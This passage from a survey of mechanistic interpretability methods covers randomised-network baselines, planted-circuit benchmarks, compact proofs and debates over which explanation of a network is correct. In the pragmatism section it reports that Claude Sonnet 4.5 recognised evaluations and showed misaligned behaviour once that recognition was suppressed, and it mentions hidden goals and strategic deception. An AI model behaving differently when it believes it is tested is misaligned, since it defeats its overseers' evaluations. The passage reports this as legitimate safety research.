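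Other results are more favourable to dictionaries. *Towards Monosemanticity* found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Most of the stable entries that Gerasimov and colleagues found also depended on GPT-2's training. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average description score isn't evidence that dictionaries learn something from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

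*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance matches. The paper recommends running the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

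p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 randomised networks match the real one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With only 20 networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, also just under 0.05, so the test can take little compute.

The paper applies the test to linear probes. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

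A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia 160M and randomised only the layers after them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places with an R² of about 0.45 from the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better, so training the later layers had added something to the geography already in the word vectors.

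The choice of comparison therefore determines what a result means. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, randomising the later layers tests what those layers add, and rotating the activations at random tests whether the original axes matter. None of these comparisons can distinguish between two explanations that fit the trained network equally well, because both would get the same p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the test a low bar for this reason, and asks researchers to report every explanation their evidence allows, along with the uncertainty.

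### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can check a method directly on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr builds such networks by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer. But these networks are very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP block and rewarded the network for responding to patches as the program would. An unassigned component could still do part of the calculation, and patching only the assigned ones wouldn't reveal it, so they also patched the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained until both kinds of patch gave the right result every time on held-out inputs.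 The benchmark has 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for the task with Mary and John.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, recovered the planted circuits significantly better than a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on ordinary models were much less clear. A fast approximation to patching did poorly, but a refined version was close to ACDC.

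The planted basis favours methods that patch whole components, because each step occupies a whole head or block and training made these components respond correctly to patches. The results don't show how well the same methods would find a variable spread across many components or stored along a rotated direction. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because a network that performs a single task has too few features to show superposition.

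Planted circuits can also reveal problems with the scores researchers use to judge circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten InterpBench circuits and four published circuits from pretrained models. They made many variants of each circuit by replacing some of its components while keeping its size the same. They then compared each circuit's faithfulness score (how closely its output probabilities matched the model's) with how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts.

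With resampling, the altered circuit that gave the model's answer less often had the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. With zero ablation, the figure reached 70% on two tasks. On one of these, the planted circuit gave the model's answer at least 97% of the time, but the altered circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the altered circuit gave the model's answer less often than the planted one by an average of 61 percentage points.

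Geng and colleagues measured the circuits' answers under resampling, so some of the errors with zero ablation show only that the two ablation methods disagree. That disagreement doesn't explain the errors with resampling, where the worse circuit of a pair still scored higher 13% to 24% of the time among circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained models. Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replacement values, which change the remaining components' inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected errors disappeared.

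To test sparse dictionaries, researchers plant features instead of programs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activation vectors from known directions, some of which are correlated or occur only with others. One score is the average cosine similarity between dictionary entries and the true directions they are matched to. In the earlier example with animals and dogs, the merged dictionary reconstructs every vector perfectly but scores only (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar gap with matching pursuit, a more flexible encoder that reconstructed the vectors better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 planted features to check whether common benchmark scores rise when a dictionary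 recovers more of those features.

Heap and colleagues ran a smaller test with 512 planted features in 256 dimensions. Ordinary SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, but only for a certain range of sparsity penalties. With a real model, an analyst doesn't know the true features, so can't check whether the penalty is in that range.

These benchmarks plant features as fixed directions that add together, as SAEs assume, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe theirs as a lower-bound test. A dictionary method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail if language models store features differently.

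### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that reflects how a model works should help predict what the model will do in new situations. Huang, Tao and colleagues used known mechanisms in Llama 3 8B to predict when its answers would be wrong (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025).

In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound. Huang and colleagues used DAS on ordinary prompts to locate these variables. Then, in a method they call counterfactual simulation, they copied a variable's value from a new prompt into runs on several prompts the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted, they took this as a sign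 that the model's answer to the new prompt was also correct.

The unfamiliar prompts use a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. In the task with Mary and John, they use names from a different language. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
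|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best method for familiar prices, so an analyst who tested it only on those would have had no reason to doubt it. Many places in the network contained information that predicted correctness on familiar prompts. Far fewer contained information that predicted correctness on unfamiliar prompts, and those were mostly the places where patching affected the answer.

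Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten unfamiliar settings across five tasks, but on a longer version of an instruction-following task it scored 0.860, below the 0.931 for the model's confidence. Counterfactual simulation's score of 0.856 for the new currency also depends on a hand-written rule for reading the model's answer. When Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of the first few tokens instead, the score was 0.624, no better than the other methods.

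If two candidate locations have similar interchange intervention accuracy, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's errors. Higher accuracy generally went with better predictions, but this stopped being true as accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong effects when patched but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

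However, they mainly compared causal variables with features that merely correlate with correct answers. They didn't compare rival algorithms for the same task, and they used only linear maps, so we can't tell from the experiment whether this test would reject the contrived non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues built.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The checks so far rely on samples of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all inputs. Running the network on every input also proves such a bound, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering the bound much.

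Their networks take four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input (3, 5, 7, 9), the 9 therefore gets about 92% of the attention. The input (8, 8, 8, 9) is harder because the 9 gets only 53% and the three 8s share the rest.

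There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The table gives average results for 151 trained networks.

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simpler error estimate | The same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

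The cubic proof separates the attention pattern, the copying step and the direct path around the attention head. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network correctly handles certain simple inputs, it must also correctly handle mixtures of them. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only these reduces computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

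The sub-cubic proof groups inputs further and assumes the worst case in each group. It takes a sixteenth as much work as the cubic proof, but the guarantee falls to 70.2%.

The last two rows show the value of knowing how parts of the network vary together. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. If the analyst takes the worst case of each part separately, the lower bound is 0 − 10 = −10. To get the better estimate, the analyst first moves the predictable part of the second contribution into the first, which gives the correct bound of 0. In the real networks, a version of this step doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

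The guarantee a compact proof gives is true whatever basis the analyst used to find it. A poor explanation can make the proof long or the guarantee weak, but it can't make the guarantee false. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

Wu and colleagues used such proofs to compare accounts of permutation networks, and Yip and colleagues used them to test their integral account of modular addition. With modulus 59, the brute-force method runs the hidden layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the integral, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the width of each neuron's rectangle limits the rectangle's error. Yip and colleagues can therefore bound the error for every pair from the neurons' phases and weights. The work for this bound grows with the number of neurons plus the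 modulus, while the work for brute force grows with the number of neurons times the number of pairs.

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, as with the coset account of permutation networks. If 100 errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 1, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the first case unless the analyst can rule it out. When Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They expect the problem to get worse in larger networks.

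A strong guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is the only one either, since a different explanation could lead to an equally short proof.

### Counting bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, thinks proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that errors are unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. For the networks that return the largest of several numbers, this assumption gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but without the certainty of a proof.

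ARC scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits needed to describe whatever it leaves unexplained. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, and the explanation should make this unsurprising.

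| Patterns noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE takes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, instead of 1. The last explanation leaves no bits to account for, because it shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE.

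The same accounting can compare descriptions in different bases, because it measures them all in bits. Suppose we record a neuron's response to each of 113 numbers and store each value with 8 bits, which takes 904 bits. If the responses form a single wave, the Fourier description needs about 6 bits for the frequency and 16 for the cosine and sine coefficients, or about 22 in total. If the neuron responds to only one number, the original basis needs 7 bits for the position and 8 for the size of the response, or 15 in total, while the Fourier basis needs all 113 coefficients, or 904 bits. Which basis gives the shorter description depends on the neuron.

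Counting bits also discourages arbitrary choices. Recording an arbitrary order for 112 numbers takes about 606 bits, which is about as much as an analyst saves by sorting a list to make it look smooth. Nguyen's reordering for multiplication modulo 113 takes far fewer bits because it follows the powers of 3. Specifying the 3 takes at most 7 bits, as long as the code already has a short expression for "the powers of this number".

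That condition brings back some dependence on the analyst. In a code without such an expression, the analyst has to define powers first. Any general-purpose programming language can define them, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If hundreds of neurons each save hundreds of bits, this addition hardly matters. In ARC's example, the code could use 12 more bits to match up the seven pairs of gates, and the last explanation would still rank first by a wide margin. But the second and third explanations differ by less than a tenth of a bit, so a slightly different code would reverse their order.

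The analyst also has to decide what the code should reproduce. Stretching an axis tenfold need not change the network's behaviour, but storing that coordinate to the same absolute precision then takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 more bits. A code that has to reproduce activations can therefore be shorter in one set of coordinates than in another, even when the network behaves the same in both. A code that has to reproduce only the network's outputs avoids this problem, but the analyst still has to choose the inputs and how much error to allow.

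## If several descriptions survive, is one of them correct?

Even after checks rule out many descriptions of a network, more than one good description can remain. For example, an analyst can describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters on a line with either ten dictionary entries or one curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Gurnee and colleagues call these "dual interpretations". Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether one of two such descriptions must be the correct one.

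### Realism: the network contains an explanation

Realists hold that there is a fact about how a network works, which an explanation can get right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend this view. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are:

- model-level, which means about the network itself and not the prompts and tools around it
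- ontic, or about real entities instead of convenient fictions
- causal-mechanistic, tracing each step from cause to effect without gaps
- falsifiable.

In their view, a network that generalises to new data contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. For example, ReLU(a − b) + b and (a + b + |a − b|)/2 both give the larger of a and b. But the intermediate values ReLU(a − b) and |a − b| differ whenever b is larger, so they can't both match the same activation.

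Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They apply it both to networks and to explanations of networks. Networks predict new data well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

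They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument doesn't support this, because it applies to both descriptions if two succeed equally well. The ten entries and the curve are about equally faithful, since both closely reproduce the average activation for each character count.

A realist can still be confident that the activations in the counting case represent the character count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for when activations represent a property: the activations carry information about it, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the network mistake the property. Gurnee and colleagues' probes, ablations and substitutions showed that the character count meets all three.

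*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's content from its vehicle, the internal state that carries it. The evidence establishes that the content here is the count, but not whether the vehicle is ten features or one curve. The word "feature" doesn't help settle this, because researchers use it for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

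Matching the activations more closely can't settle the question either. The best match is a complete record of the network's own arithmetic, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject as neither concise nor illuminating. A good explanation also has to compress, and they accept that the best way to compress depends on the analyst's starting concepts and goals. They give the assumptions built into sparse autoencoders as an example.

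Even "closely match" requires choosing how to measure error. Suppose the true activation vector is (10, 1), one explanation predicts (10, 0) and another predicts (9, 1). Both are off by a distance of 1. But if later layers use only the second number, the second explanation predicts the output perfectly, while the first has lost the only number that matters. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as relative to an error measure that the analyst chooses.

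### Pluralism: different descriptions for different questions

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one mechanism and explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues think researchers worry about feature splitting partly because of an assumption that one dictionary must have the right level of detail. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

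The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. For line breaking, they look like this:

| Level | What it explains | Line breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal and why the method achieves it | Start a new line when the next word won't fit |
| Algorithmic | The representations and the steps | Track the count and the line width, compare them, then check the next word's length |
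| Implementation | How the machine carries out the steps | Matrix multiplications on computer chips |

These three accounts can all be true. But the ten entries and the curve are both at the algorithmic level, so Marr's distinction doesn't explain how both can be acceptable.

Several descriptions can survive because they serve different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues use four descriptions of a language model's count of the characters in a line. Dictionary entries helped them explore the model, a subspace worked best for interventions, and a curve showed how the model builds and transforms the count. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, helped them analyse the weights of individual attention heads.

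Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. The Lagrangian version describes its state by position x and velocity v, and the Hamiltonian version by position and momentum p:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

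Describing a mass on a spring by its position and velocity leads to the equation m·dv/dt = −kx. Describing it by its position and momentum leads to two equations, dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx. Substituting p = mv turns the second description into the first. For example, a mass of 2 with velocity 4 has momentum 8, and dividing the momentum by the mass gives the velocity again. Both descriptions also give the same motion if someone pushes the mass, so a physicist can use whichever makes a problem easier.

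The ten entries and the curve come close to this, but translating between them takes some care when interventions are involved. Suppose two neighbouring entries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the curve between them is part of a circle with radius 1. A count halfway between them is (0.71, 0.71). Removing the first entry leaves (0, 0.71), which isn't on the curve, so a description that gives only a position along the curve cannot express this ablation. Gurnee and colleagues' version can, because it takes the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate and the length of the vector as its confidence. The ablated vector then represents the second entry's count with less confidence.

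The comparison with mechanics works much less well for incompatible explanations. No substitution turns ReLU(a − b) into |a − b|, because the first is 0 whenever b is larger and so loses the size of the difference. The two accounts also imply different patching results. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared only explanations that had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way. If two such explanations are each presented as the mechanism, a pluralist can't reconcile them by saying that they serve different purposes.

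*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines pluralism about questions with a stricter view of answers. An analyst first chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations and a measure of error. Each explanation e then has a score:

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the error measure. No choice of questions is correct for every purpose, but once the analyst has made these choices, which explanation has the lowest score is an objective matter. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

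For a network that returns the larger of two numbers, the two formulas tie at zero when the questions are only about outputs. Adding questions about patching breaks the tie. Removing questions cannot help single out a perfect explanation, because every explanation that is perfect on the full set is also perfect on the smaller one.

A realist could accept all this, since finding the one true algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out, and simplicity doesn't always provide that evidence. Under the framework, an analyst can also still choose questions that favour a particular explanation, as long as they report the choice.

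### Pragmatism: judging an explanation by its use

A pragmatist can ask which description helps to predict or control the model, rather than which one is true. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work of this kind, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained the change. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was first author of the modular addition study, one of the field's most complete pieces of reverse-engineering.

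*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends measuring progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The vector was useful whether or not it was the model's one true feature for "this is a test".

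The team applied the same standard to its own work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. Some designs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, but the error was still substantial, and the team found it hard to say what the reduction meant. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few entries in an autoencoder's dictionary would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. Dictionaries did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal in a model. The team concluded that dictionaries are good for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

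In the counting study, the dictionary led Gurnee and colleagues to the character count, which they then studied directly by wrapping ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A pragmatist would see no reason to choose between the dictionary entries and the curve, because each was useful at a different stage.

Usefulness on known tasks isn't enough to support claims about unseen behaviour, though, because two explanations can be equally useful on every task researchers have tried and differ on the next one. The probe that best predicted Llama's errors on familiar prices did much worse when the currency changed. Subtracting a vector from Sonnet 4.5 revealed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, but the model may still recognise tests in some way the vector doesn't affect.

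The DeepMind team acknowledges this problem. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of these but fail on strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy could differ from the real goal and to test on different data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a usefulness benchmark also needs a comparison with randomised networks.

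Proxy tasks can include predictions, which brings pragmatism closer to realism. A pragmatist would count Gurnee and colleagues' "@@" experiment as a success because their account of the counting heads predicted something new, while a realist would say the prediction succeeded because the account is at least partly true. The realist's claim matters to anyone who wants to rely on the account for other unfamiliar inputs, because without it they have little reason to expect the success to continue.

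### Invariance: keeping what the descriptions share

Another response is to attribute to the network only what all adequate descriptions share. For example, rotating a vector changes its coordinates but not its length, so the length is a better candidate for a fact about the network than any coordinate.

Hu and colleagues propose a more cautious version. They start from the principle that every inference about a mechanism depends on measurement, so researchers should first ask how much of a result comes from the way they obtained it. They then treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test against neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. Researchers who studied only those selective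 neurons would have missed how the information was organised.

Once researchers know what the parts do and how they depend on one another, they should look for what stays the same across training runs, model sizes and other conditions. Hu and colleagues cite the recurring subspaces of sparse dictionaries and circuits that keep roughly the same algorithm while their components change. The result may support the original unit, favour a more abstract one, or show that several levels capture different parts of the mechanism. Researchers then repeat the process with the revised unit.

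In both descriptions of the counting case, the model tracks the count, nearby counts have similar activations, and replacing one count with another changes where the line breaks. Only one of the descriptions uses ten dictionary entries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows on an artificial circle that a dictionary can slightly lower its training loss by covering the circle with more entries, each active less often. In tests on other artificial shapes, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that the number of entries allowed to be active also matters. If it is too low, unrelated shapes share entries, and if it is too high, redundant entries describe each point.

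The ten entries aren't arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ones in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to line width. But an analyst should be more confident that the model has a graded count than that it has ten counting features.

The main objection to invariance is that the analyst has to decide which descriptions are adequate before looking for what they share. If the standard is too loose, they share almost nothing. For example, a straight-line probe predicts the character count very well. If predicting well is enough to make a description adequate, the curve's bends are no longer common to all adequate descriptions, even though attention heads use the curve's shape to detect the end of a line. If the analyst allows unrestricted alignment maps, every algorithm for the task fits, and the descriptions share little more than the network's outputs.

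A standard can also be too narrow. If an analyst compares only sparse autoencoders, the results may agree because the autoencoders all assume sparse, linear features, and the analyst could mistake this shared assumption for a property of the network.

Keeping only what the surviving circuits share can also fail when components are redundant. In the earlier example of a network with two redundant components, A and B, a circuit with either one alone reproduces every output. An analyst who kept only the overlap between these two circuits would discard both components, although the network uses both. Requiring circuits to predict the effects of interventions as well would avoid this mistake, but the analyst can't derive that requirement from the overlap.

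Hu and colleagues' repeated cycle eases this problem, because later evidence can change the standard as well as the unit. Researchers still have to start with some standard. If groups that start with different standards reach the same account, that would be good evidence that the account reflects the network, but nothing guarantees that they will.
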